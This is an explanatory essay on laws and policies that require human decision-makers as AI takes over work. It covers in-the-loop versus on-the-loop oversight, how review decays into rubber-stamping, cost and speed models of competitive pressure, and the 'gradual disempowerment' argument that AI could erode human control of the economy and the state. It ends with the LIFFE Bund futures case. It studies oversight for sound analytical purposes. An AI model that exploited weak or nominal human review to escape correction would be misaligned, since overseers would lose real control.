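# Institutions that require human decision-makers as AI takes over human roles

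## What it means to require a human decision

Many institutions must follow human-decision requirements, which are laws, contracts, professional rules or internal policies that require a person to make, approve or carry out a given decision or task. Some of these rules are recent responses to artificial intelligence (AI), but others are older. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of such rules, points out that lawmakers drafted some of them before anyone had reason to ask whether a machine might make the decision. Once a machine can do the work faster, more cheaply or better than a person, it becomes unclear what will happen to the rule or to the institution that must follow it.

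Three examples illustrate the range of requirements for a human decision. An official at a benefits office must sign every refusal before it goes out. A driver must sit in a vehicle while it moves, even if it steers itself. An officer must approve a strike before the weapon fires.

### Decisions and physical work

The benefits official is required to make a decision. She could sign from another city, and software alone can make her judgment look redundant. The driver is required to do physical work, or at least to be physically present in the seat. Replacing everything the driver's body can do takes sensors and motors as well as good software. Many jobs combine decisions with physical work. A train driver decides when to brake and also climbs down to look at a damaged coupling, and a machine may take over the braking long before any robot can manage the climb.

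Whether a person still has a part in a task also depends on how one describes the task. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, if the task is to move an elevator to the requested floor, no person has replaced the elevator operator. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding and the machine carries it out. The same ambiguity matters much more for the strike. A rule that covers only the selection and attack of targets leaves out the people who build and run the software that recommends targets, although those recommendations can be just as lethal. Compiling a list of five names is a decision, as is an officer's approval of one of them.

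### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves or initiates the action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead only in the second case.

Military writers use the terms most carefully. In the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. That includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch. The 2024 edition describes on-the-loop weapons as ones whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement, and reserves "out of the loop" for weapons that, once switched on, select and engage targets with no further intervention. But Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that supervision of an on-the-loop weapon can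 be so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

Outside the military, "human in the loop" has a much looser meaning. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found technology companies using it for a chatbot that waits for a prompt, an AI agent that hands back control when it needs a password or payment details, and a person who checks the finished work. Crootof and colleagues, for the purposes of their legal analysis, count people "on the loop" as in it. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the system can do when that person is away.

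### Nominal and meaningful review

Even a strict in-the-loop rule does not determine how much the person contributes. In *nominal review*, a person formally approves the machine's output without the time, knowledge or authority to change it. In *meaningful review*, the person understands the output, can check it against other information and has the authority to overturn it.

Regulators make roughly the same distinction. The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* cites European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Under those guidelines, a decision is still fully automated if someone routinely applies the machine's profiles without influencing the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions,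 adopts four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The system must offer a way to intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, be free in practice to override the system, and have intentions that fit the job. The last condition matters because a reviewer whose manager counts files closed per hour may have the first three and still approve everything.

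Human review that began in good faith can become a formality. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Reviewers are more prone to it when they are short of time or believe the machine knows more than they do, because both discourage them from looking for contrary evidence.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine usually does it. A caseworker who has not calculated an entitlement from the original documents in three years has little basis for questioning the machine's figure, even with an hour to spare and full authority to change it.

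The EDPS also raises a problem from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Meaningful review therefore requires some independent ground for rejecting the result, since the reviewer cannot always redo the machine's work.

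### Four reasons, and four tests of success

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human decision-maker. Four matter most when a machine could take the job: the person reduces errors, gives others someone to hold responsible, shows respect to the individual whom the decision affects, or keeps a job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) give similar practical and ethical grounds in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*: catching bad outputs, accountability, and the place of human judgment in decisions about people's lives. An arrangement that succeeds on one of these grounds can fail badly on another.

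A human decision-maker may reduce errors by spotting a plain mistake, correcting a bias or noticing a fact that the software does not account for. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate.

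Accuracy justifies requiring a human decision only if people using AI make fewer errors than the AI alone. *Augmentation* means that people with AI do better than people alone. *Synergy* means that they do better than either people or AI alone, and the requirement has to meet this standard where the AI is already more accurate than people. Suppose that officers working alone get 100 claims in 1,000 wrong, the software alone gets 60 wrong, and officers using the software get 80 wrong. This augmentation is a good reason to give officers the software, but it doesn't justify keeping the officers, because the software alone would make 20 fewer errors.

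This test can be too harsh when applied only to ordinary days. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat synergy as the most demanding of three standards for oversight, above detecting errors and taking over when the system fails. A pilot who adds nothing on a thousand smooth flights may prevent a crash on the next one. Errors are also not all equal, since wrongly refusing a disabled person's claim is a different sort of mistake from overpaying someone by ten euros.

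**Someone to hold responsible.** This test concerns the position of the person who answers for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold the human responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final call. Without these, she is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome she could not affect. Elish also uses the term "moral crumple zone". Just as part of a car collapses to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it. Gaube and colleagues call responsibility without the agency to prevent harm an illusion of human control. An arrangement can fail this test even if the error rate is low, for example when the system errs once a year and the wrong person loses her career for it.

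**Respect for the person affected.** Some legal scholars hold that a machine which makes a serious decision about someone treats that person as an object. In the strong version of this argument, people are owed human attention itself, a view the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called "neo-Luddite". In a weaker version, they are owed what a human can provide: a chance to tell their side, reasons they can understand, and a way to contest the result. Both versions judge a system by how it treats the person, so a more accurate system could still fail. The argument's weight depends on the decision, and it matters more in sentencing a defendant, who has a claim to a hearing, than in intercepting a missile.

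**Protection of jobs.** A human may be required simply to preserve the job, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role. The requirement succeeds if the job still exists, and how well its holder contributes to the decision hardly matters. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale makes a serious case for protecting jobs. He argues that meaningful work supports both self-worth and the government of communities, and that wages pay for the consumption the economy depends on. The objection is that protecting jobs may hurt other people. Patients suffer if the protected doctors do more harm than the software would, and everyone who buys goods is worse off if truck freight becomes more expensive and less safe.

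People who want a human to make a decision do not always give their real reason. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that humans are needed to correct errors, and that this narrows the debate, because one remedy for errors is to demand better software. Their example is an automated truck with an alert human at the wheel. That human might be there to handle emergencies, to satisfy a union or to take the blame after a crash, and one cannot judge whether the arrangement works without knowing which. A regulator might also require human approval of each high-speed financial trade in order to slow trading down, and that rule could look useless if it were judged only by whether it corrects errors.

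### Four fates of a rule

Once a machine can do the work, a requirement that a human decide can have roughly four outcomes. An example with an invented agency and figures shows how they differ.

A hypothetical public fund insures workers against accidents and decides 1,000 claims a day. Its statute requires an officer to approve every decision. An officer working from the papers can handle 20 claims a day, so the fund employs 50 officers. It then buys software that drafts all 1,000 decisions overnight.

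*Bypass* occurs when work moves to a rival, place or legal form that the human-decision requirement does not cover. Suppose employers may instead insure with private companies outside the statute. These companies let the software decide, pay claims within minutes and charge lower premiums. The fund obeys the rule throughout, but after a few years it decides only 300 claims a day, with an officer approving each one. The private companies decide the other 700 without anyone's approval. Work could also move without a rival, for instance if the fund transferred its claims to a subsidiary outside the statute.

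Budget pressure can produce *nominal review* even without a competitor. The fund cuts 45 posts, keeps five officers, and gives each of them 200 drafts a day. With six hours at the screen, an officer has 108 seconds per claim. The approve button is on the first page, while an override requires a memo to the manager. An officer still signs every file. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under a system's influence, and this would be an extreme case.

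In a *redesigned role*, people do different work instead of approving every output. The legislature might amend the statute so that the software can grant claims by itself and officers decide the refusals. If 200 of the drafts are refusals and a proper check takes 12 minutes, an officer can do 30 a day and the fund needs seven officers. Three more people sample the granted claims, look for drift in the error rate and can halt the system. This resembles what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, whereas real-time oversight checks single outputs. Humans are now in the loop for refusals and on the loop for grants. Only ten of the 50 people remain, so the redesign fails to protect jobs, though it may serve refused claimants better than the 108-second checks did. Faas and colleagues also warn that monitoring can become monotonous and remote from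 the expertise for which the organisation hired its staff.

In the last possibility, the rule holds and every claim gets *meaningful review*. At 30 checks a day each, 34 officers are needed for 1,000 daily claims, so the software saves 16 posts, compared with 45 under nominal review. Staff time is not the only requirement. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends a cap on each reviewer's workload, authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, and regular tests of reviewers' decisions without the software, which would reveal deskilling. If the officers had to correct drafts constantly, the EDPS would consider that a defect in the software and a reason to keep it out of service.

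The fund with 34 officers and the fund with five have similar records, since both can show an approval on every file. The number of overrides does not reliably distinguish them either, because a rate near zero could mean excellent software or officers who have stopped reading. A better test, from the checklist, is to plant known errors where this would not harm real claimants and record how many the reviewers catch. A fund that employs 34 officers to pass such a test is paying 29 more salaries than the letter of its statute requires.

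## Why competition puts pressure on human-decision rules

An institution can fully comply with a human-decision requirement and still lose its work to competitors that aren't bound by it. The pressure comes partly from those competitors' greater speed and partly from their lower costs. Some researchers expect it to affect governments as well as firms. Others think it is weaker than it looks or will take decades to matter.

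### Speed

Suppose a lender takes ten hours to decide a loan application, including one hour for an officer's review. The lender buys software that does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, in 5.4 minutes. The officer still takes an hour, so a decision now takes 65.4 minutes, about 9.2 times faster than before. A rival whose software also does the officer's part 100 times faster needs only six minutes.

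Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors. Let *s* be the share of the original time that the human step takes, and let *k* be the factor by which everything else speeds up. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, and the overall gain in speed is its inverse:

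speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

With *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 100, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, so the speed-up is 9.17. For the rival, *s* is zero, so the speed-up is *k*, or 100.

As *k* grows, the lender's speed-up approaches a limit of 1/*s*, which is ten. If the next version of the software is 1,000 times faster than people, the lender goes from 9.2 times its original speed to 9.9, while the rival goes from 100 to 1,000. Better AI therefore puts the lender further behind even if the officer works as well as before. After the first upgrade, her hour already makes up 92% of the time a decision takes, so a manager who wants faster decisions will look at it first.

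To be even half as fast as its rival, the lender would have to decide in 12 minutes. The software uses 5.4 of them, which leaves 6.6 for the officer. That is perhaps enough time to read the software's summary, but not to ring the applicant's employer and check the payslips, which she could do in an hour. Competition on speed can thus make a meaningful review nominal without anyone deciding to abolish it.

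Amdahl's law concerns the delay on a single case, but a lender can process as many cases a day as it likes by hiring more loan officers. If borrowers don't mind waiting an extra hour, the lender's problem is wages rather than the delay. A family that will wait three weeks for a surveyor has little reason to change banks over an hour, but a securities trader may lose the whole value of a trade in that time.

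### Cost

A firm that cares only about profit will compare the cost of the human step with what it gets in return. Let *h* be the cost of the step per decision, including any business lost through delay. Let *e*H be the share of decisions that are wrong with the human step and *e*A the share that are wrong without it, and let *L* be the firm's loss per error. If the firm drops a step that the law requires, a regulator catches the breach with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*.

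With the human, each decision costs the firm *h* + *e*H*L* on average. Without her it costs *e*A*L* + *pF*. The firm keeps her as long as the first amount is no larger than the second, which rearranges to:

*h* ≤ *pF* + (*e*A − *e*H)*L*

The right-hand side is the expected penalty plus the value of the errors the human prevents. The following table uses invented figures, with *h* = $5 and *L* = $1,000.

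| Error gap, *e*A − *e*H | Value to the firm of the human's effect on errors, per decision | Expected penalty (*pF*) needed to keep her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $10 | none |
| 0.2 points | $2 | $3 |
| −0.2 points | −$2 | $7 |

When the gap is one point, the human prevents ten errors in every 1,000 decisions, and the firm would pay for her even if no law required it. When the gap is 0.2 points, she prevents only two, and the firm loses $3 per decision by keeping her unless the expected penalty covers that loss. If the regulator catches one breach in 100, the penalty has to be at least $300 for each decision. In the last row, the software is more accurate alone because the human overrides it wrongly more often than rightly. The penalty must then reach $700 to keep her in place, and keeping her adds two errors per 1,000 decisions. Only experiments on actual reviewers can show which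 row describes a given job.

A firm can move down the table because its software improves, even if the law and the officer stay the same. Past compliance is therefore a poor guide to whether a penalty works. A regulator might see every lender in the country using human reviewers and credit its penalty, when the lenders had their own reasons for keeping the reviewers and would have kept them without it.

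The firm also ignores any harm that it doesn't bear. Suppose a wrong decision costs the lender $200 and the applicant $800. At a gap of one point, the officer prevents $10 of harm for $5, so keeping her is worthwhile for society. But the lender's share of that $10 is only $2, so it drops her unless it expects a penalty of at least $3. If the lender had to compensate wronged applicants, it would count the other $800 too. Compensation for errors would still leave out the value of a hearing to an applicant who was rightly refused.

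Besides real review and no review, a firm can pay someone to click "approve". Suppose the click costs 30 cents and inspectors check only that a person approved the file. Real review and the click then protect the firm equally well from the penalty, so *pF* does not affect the choice between them. Real review costs $4.70 more but, at a gap of 0.2 points, saves only $2 in errors, so the firm chooses the click however large the fine is. Fines can produce meaningful review only if inspectors can tell it apart from nominal review, for instance by using the planted errors that the EDPS recommends.

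Without competition, a profitable firm whose owners believe in human judgment can keep paying the extra $3 per decision for it. If a rival charges $3 less and customers leave, the firm can no longer afford to.

### Rivals outside the rule

A rule requiring a human reviewer puts no competitor at a disadvantage if all of them must follow it. They all pay for the reviewer and pass the cost to customers. The rule comes under pressure when customers can buy from sellers it doesn't cover.

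Craft guilds offer a historical model of this. Guilds were associations of skilled workers that controlled who could practise a trade in a town, and some fought machines that threatened their members' earnings. In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, Desmet, Greif and Parente (2017) try to explain why England industrialised nearly two centuries before China. They argue that a market large enough to justify buying expensive machines, which is a common explanation, is not sufficient, because organised craftsmen may still block the machines. In their model, industrialisation depends on how strongly the areas under different guilds compete for the same buyers.

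In a simplified, hypothetical example, a town's weavers' guild bans mechanical looms, and a length of hand-woven cloth costs ten shillings. A neighbouring town allows the looms and sells cloth for six. If transport costs five shillings, the machine-made cloth costs eleven in the first town and nobody there buys it, so the ban protects the weavers' income. If a better road then cuts transport to two shillings, the machine-made cloth costs eight, and the weavers lose their customers even though everyone in their town still obeys the ban. A local merchant who adopted the looms could now sell in both towns, so he has more reason to fight the guild, and its members have less to gain from resisting.

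Desmet and colleagues also calibrated their model to historical data on competition between places, and it reproduced the timing of industrialisation in England and China. Two countries are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways that could have affected the timing. The mechanism is still plausible. London's futures exchange experienced something similar in the late 1990s, when an electronic rival in Frankfurt took much of its trade in German bond futures.

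Credit scores and translated contracts can be delivered from anywhere at almost no cost, so a human-decision requirement on either is exposed to outside competition, much as a guild was when good roads brought in outside goods. Bus rides cannot be imported, so a requirement for human drivers faces less of this pressure. A legislature can also remove the advantage of being outside by applying its rule to any provider that serves its residents, wherever it is based. The guild model helps predict whether a restriction will last, but not whether it should, because guilds protected their members' pay, whereas a modern requirement may protect a patient.

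### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that people could lose control over all three without any AI system seizing power, because individuals and institutions would follow ordinary incentives to replace people with machines.

They start from the claim that these large systems serve human wants fairly well now but aren't guaranteed to keep doing so. People influence the systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought. About 60% of US national income goes to labour and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, so businesses depend on people both to make things and to buy them.

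If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little against an employer that can run without the strikers, and people who lose their wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push firms to replace people, since a company that insists on strict human oversight may be unable to compete with one that hands decisions to AI. They add that employers must pay taxes on human workers and meet safety standards for them, but have few equivalent costs for AI systems. People may also stop training for work that they expect machines to take over. Having fewer trained reviewers would raise *e*H in the cost inequality, which gives firms another reason to drop the human step.

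The argument also assumes that AI will follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do, and that failures in one system spread to others, as when companies use their profits to lobby for weaker regulation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if both assumptions hold, and the economy, culture and the state all drift away from what people want, humans could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. They regard this as a possible route to human extinction.

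Their argument about the state is the most relevant to human-decision requirements. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and Kulveit and colleagues follow historians and political scientists who see this need as a reason why states extended schooling and political rights. They point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so can neglect their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers might be in a similar position. Human soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from, and automated forces would remove that limit.

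Oil states are an imperfect comparison. Norway has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and still answers to its voters, although it was a democracy before it had oil. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, because they supply little labour, yet politicians in many democracies court them for their votes. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting can protect people once the state no longer needs their work. They argue that if citizens live on payments from the state, the state has leverage over them and taxation is no longer linked to representation.

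A legal requirement for a human decision is a weaker safeguard than a practical need for one. A general who needs soldiers to fight must take their refusal seriously. If machines could do the fighting and only a statute required a soldier's consent, the government could amend the statute, though it might have to do so in public and against opposition in parliament or the courts, which would at least cause delay. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their proposed remedies but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap. The more people give up by following such a rule, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and a country that is alone in keeping the rule may fall behind others.

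### The case that AI will spread slowly and firms will want control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute both how quickly this would happen and the idea that markets reward firms for giving up control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its large economic effects to take decades.

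Electric power was available for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag in software that predicts people's behaviour. They earlier compiled about 50 uses of such software, such as estimating the risk that a parent will mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

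Safety is one reason for the delay. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made.

They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, though this use amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is too old to show current adoption. The history of electricity better supports their general point that institutions have time to adapt. But slow adoption does not by itself change the direction of the pressure, since a lender could still lose customers gradually over 20 years.

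Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that "[p]oorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." In the cost inequality, this means that *e*A − *e*H stays large for firms that remove human control altogether, and that those firms bear enough of *L* to care. Their main example is self-driving cars. Uber, which they describe as having a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a stronger safety record. They think safety helped cause success in these cases.

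A car crash is easy to see and to trace to a company. Social media has developed differently because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a given harm, and because competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on such algorithms. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects a tenant, her case may be closer to the social media user's than to the crash victim's. She may never learn of the error, and the landlord may have little reason to look for it once the flat is filled.

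For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation. They note that competition eroded safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation until regulators made companies bear the cost of poor safety. This contradicts the premise that firms that resist the pressure will lose to those that don't, because regulation makes their rivals resist it too. The argument therefore requires a regulator with authority over the whole market. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents from careless adoption mostly hurt the country that was careless. They don't cover military AI, although military competition is one of the main reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for states to hand over decisions.

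The two sides are close on the narrower question of a human in the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every AI decision, the usual result is either a rubber stamp or defeat by a less safe competitor. They want people to keep control in other ways, such as audits, monitoring and automatic stops, which slow decisions much less. If the lender's officer spent her hour on one application in ten, chosen at random, and left the rest to the software, the average decision would take about 12 minutes instead of 65. However, the other nine applicants would get no human decision, which matters if the rule exists to give each of them a hearing.

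In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market. He cites average GDP growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But they say the argument from slow adoption has limits, because an attacker can use a new AI capability without first reorganising a company. A hospital that requires a person to approve each defensive measure on its network could face fully automated attacks long before it faces a fully automated competitor.

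The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees more broadly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the original essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI without also giving it the right goals. If the group is right about adoption, institutions have much less time to write new rules. Regulation could still stop a race between firms, but it would have to come sooner.

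### The case that people remain the bottleneck

Some economists doubt that institutions will stop needing people soon. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which production depends on "weak links", tasks that hold back the whole process if done badly or slowly. A companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

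The simplest version of this idea has the same mathematics as Amdahl's law. Output is the harmonic mean of productivity across 20 equally important tasks, so the least productive tasks affect it most. If machines become infinitely productive at 17 of the tasks and the other three don't change, output rises only by a factor of 20/3, or about 6.7. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, is one half in this example. If it were one quarter, the same productivity gains would less than double output.

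The economists Jones and Tonetti find that weak links also limited the gains from past automation. In a draft with preliminary numbers, they estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. About half of past economic growth came from automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their talk at Princeton. Yet growth did not explode, because the tasks that machines could not do held it back.

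If this pattern continues, people keep their economic importance for a long time, and with it the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. How long this lasts is uncertain even within the model. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from the Jones and Tonetti paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable only after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier. The disagreement is largely about how soon machines will do the last few tasks, and the historical data cannot settle that.

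Automating part of a job can also make the human part more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which every task must go well for the result to be worth much. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker has more time for the rest, and her income can rise. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. Under a human-decision requirement, this would lower *e*H, since a reviewer with more time per case should catch more errors. But the employer has to leave her that time, which the hypothetical insurance fund did not do when it cut 45 of its 50 officers.

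The bottleneck argument is strong when machines can't do the human's task. It is much weaker when a machine could do the task and only a rule keeps the person in place, because competitors not bound by the rule don't have that bottleneck. If the model is right, pressure to replace that person will probably grow as other tasks are automated. In the 20-task example, automating the first 17 tasks raises output to 6.7 times its original level. Automating an 18th raises it to 10 times and a 19th to 20 times, leaving the last human task as the only limit. If that task is a legally required signature, removing it would raise output more than any earlier step.

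The change could also be sudden, even if the technology improves smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb show that automation may be worthwhile only when a firm automates several tasks together. An employer might keep its reviewers for years while the software gets better, then replace them all in one reorganisation. A long period without replacements would therefore not prove that the human role was safe.

Jones adds that weak links may make the risks of AI arrive sooner and its benefits later, because someone who damages a single link, such as the financial system, can harm everyone who depends on it. This makes a good human check on that link more valuable to society. But much of that value goes to people outside the firm that pays for the check, so the firm doesn't take it into account.

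### Institutions without a rival

The argument from competition assumes that an institution that keeps a slow human step can lose its work to one that does not. This is false for institutions with a legal monopoly. If a criminal court takes a year to reach a verdict, the prosecutor cannot take the defendant to a faster court run by software. Only a medical licensing board can license a doctor, and only a government can issue its passports. In the guild model's terms, no neighbouring town sells the same thing. A human-decision requirement at such an institution can survive any gap in speed or cost that voters and legislators will tolerate.

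An institution's monopoly protects its human-decision rule less when people have alternatives. Two companies in a dispute can avoid their local courts by settling, hiring a private arbitrator or agreeing by contract to use another country's courts. A licensing board can decide who may call herself a doctor, but it cannot easily stop patients from asking a chatbot about their symptoms, so a growing share of medical advice may come from sources the board doesn't control.

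AI can also put pressure on an institution that has no competitors by increasing its workload. Suppose a small claims court has ten judges who hear 1,000 cases a month, and software makes filing so easy that people bring 3,000. The government can pay for 20 more judges, let the queue grow, cut each hearing to a third of its length, or allow software to decide some cases. Every option except hiring more judges reduces what a claimant gets from the requirement that a judge decide.

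A monopoly shields both good and bad human decisions from competition. In the last row of the cost table, the human adds two errors to every 1,000 decisions. A firm with competitors would have a reason to notice this and change the arrangement, but a court or agency could keep making those errors for decades, harming the people whose cases it decides.

A government with a monopoly at home still competes with other governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate partly because those that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind those that do not. This pressure will be stronger on some state functions than on others. A slow air defence system might give a foreign power an advantage, whereas a slow probate court only delays heirs and costs them money.

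## Past cases: futures traders and railway firemen

Two twentieth-century industries kept people in jobs that machines had started to do, while competitors were taking their business. Members of the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) traded by shouting at each other on a floor, and LIFFE lost its most prestigious contract to a German exchange that traded on screens. US railroads had to carry firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, and were still negotiating over this requirement decades later. Each industry had other troubles at the same time, so neither case is a simple lesson about clinging to human labour.

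### The Bund contract

A future is a promise to buy or sell something on a set date at a price fixed today. The Bund future is a contract on long-term German government bonds. A bank that owns such bonds can protect itself by selling Bund futures, because if bond prices fall, its gain on the futures roughly covers its loss on the bonds. Speculators like the contract because they put down only a small deposit, called a margin, instead of the full value. In the 1990s each contract covered bonds with a face value of 250,000 marks.

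Traders look for a liquid market, where they can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 400 contracts. On a busy exchange, it gets an average price one tick (the smallest step in price) below the current price. On a quiet exchange, buyers are scarce and the average is three ticks below. A tick was worth 25 marks per contract, so selling on the quiet exchange costs the fund an extra 20,000 marks. If the quiet exchange waived a fee of half a mark per contract, the fund would save only 200 marks.

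Every trader therefore wants to trade where the others trade. A rival exchange struggles to get started even with better technology, because the first traders to move pay the most. The weavers' guild in the earlier model had no such protection, because each customer could switch to cheaper cloth without waiting for anyone else.

### Pit and screen

LIFFE opened in 1982 and launched its Bund contract in 1988. *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (Sarkar and Tozzi 1998), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how an order travelled through a futures exchange with a trading floor. A customer phoned a broker, who sent the order to a booth on the exchange floor. A clerk carried it to a trader in the pit, or signalled it by hand, and the trader shouted until someone took the other side. Both traders wrote the deal down, and at the end of the day the clearing house checked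 that their records agreed.

Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which seventeen German banks founded in 1990, had no trading floor. Traders typed orders into terminals, and a central computer matched buyers with sellers by price and time of entry.

LIFFE had imposed a human-decision requirement on itself. During normal hours, a person on the floor had to carry out each trade. The exchange could have dropped this requirement at any time, and it had already been running an electronic system for trading outside pit hours since 1989.

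It had some good reasons for keeping the pit. Traders there could watch each other and guess who was anxious to sell. Skilled floor traders could fill large or complicated orders with little effect on the price, while firms that traded big blocks on DTB complained that they paid more than small traders. *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998), a Bank of England study, found that transaction costs were similar on the two exchanges, but that trading tended to move towards the pit when prices were volatile.

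But the pit was expensive to run. DTB calculated that the labour costs of trading the Bund were two to three times higher in London. DTB stood to gain from making London look expensive, but LIFFE's fees were also higher. According to Sarkar and Tozzi, LIFFE charged about $1.50 for buying and selling one contract, and DTB charged $0.66.

### From stalemate to collapse

DTB launched its own, nearly identical Bund contract in November 1990, but at first few traders outside the German banks used it. In mid-1991 the leading banks with a stake in DTB made a gentlemen's agreement to stand ready to buy and sell Bund futures there at any time, although London was more liquid. Cantillon and Yin (2007) report in *How and When Do Markets Tip?* that DTB's market share rose to almost 20% by mid-July. From 1992 to 1996 it stayed at about 30%. In 1996 an observer could reasonably have concluded that pit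 trading and screen trading would continue to share the market.

LIFFE's directors were still confident in open outcry, or trading by shouting in pits, well after that. In July 1997, the board told the annual meeting that open outcry was "the fairest and most efficient" system and would remain the main one for the foreseeable future, according to *The end of Liffe as we know it* (Hulse, 1998). LIFFE then had around 70% of the Bund market. Jörg Franke, a director of the German stock exchange, said he was pleased that London was keeping open outcry and predicted that London would eventually change.

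In August DTB extended its trading hours to match LIFFE's, and in September both exchanges stopped charging transaction fees on the Bund. In January 1998 DTB introduced a new, much cheaper fee structure, and it overtook LIFFE that month. In an article published the same month, Sarkar and Tozzi judged that electronic systems were unlikely to match floor traders at large and complex trades "anytime soon". They may have been right about what floor traders could do, but that ability didn't keep Bund trading on the floor.

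LIFFE reversed its policy in March and announced an electronic system that would run alongside the pits by the last quarter of 1999. This timetable was far too slow, as LIFFE's share had fallen to 19% in April (Verity 1998, *Liffe still losing ground to rival*). In May the exchange brought the date forward by six months, and in June its members voted 97.5% in favour of electronic trading (Verity 1998, *Liffe sees its future in electronic trading*). By the time LIFFE moved its Bund contract fully to screens in August, it had hardly any Bund trading left.

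| Period | DTB's share | LIFFE's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 19% | 81% | Sarkar and Tozzi |
| 1992–1996 | about 30% | about 70% | Cantillon and Yin |
| 1997, whole year | about 42% | about 58% | Sarkar and Tozzi |
| End of January 1998 | 56.5% | 43.5% | Hulse |
| End of February 1998 | 61% | 39% | Hulse |
| April 1998 | 81% | 19% | Verity |
| July 1998, typical day | about 96% | about 4% | Hulse |

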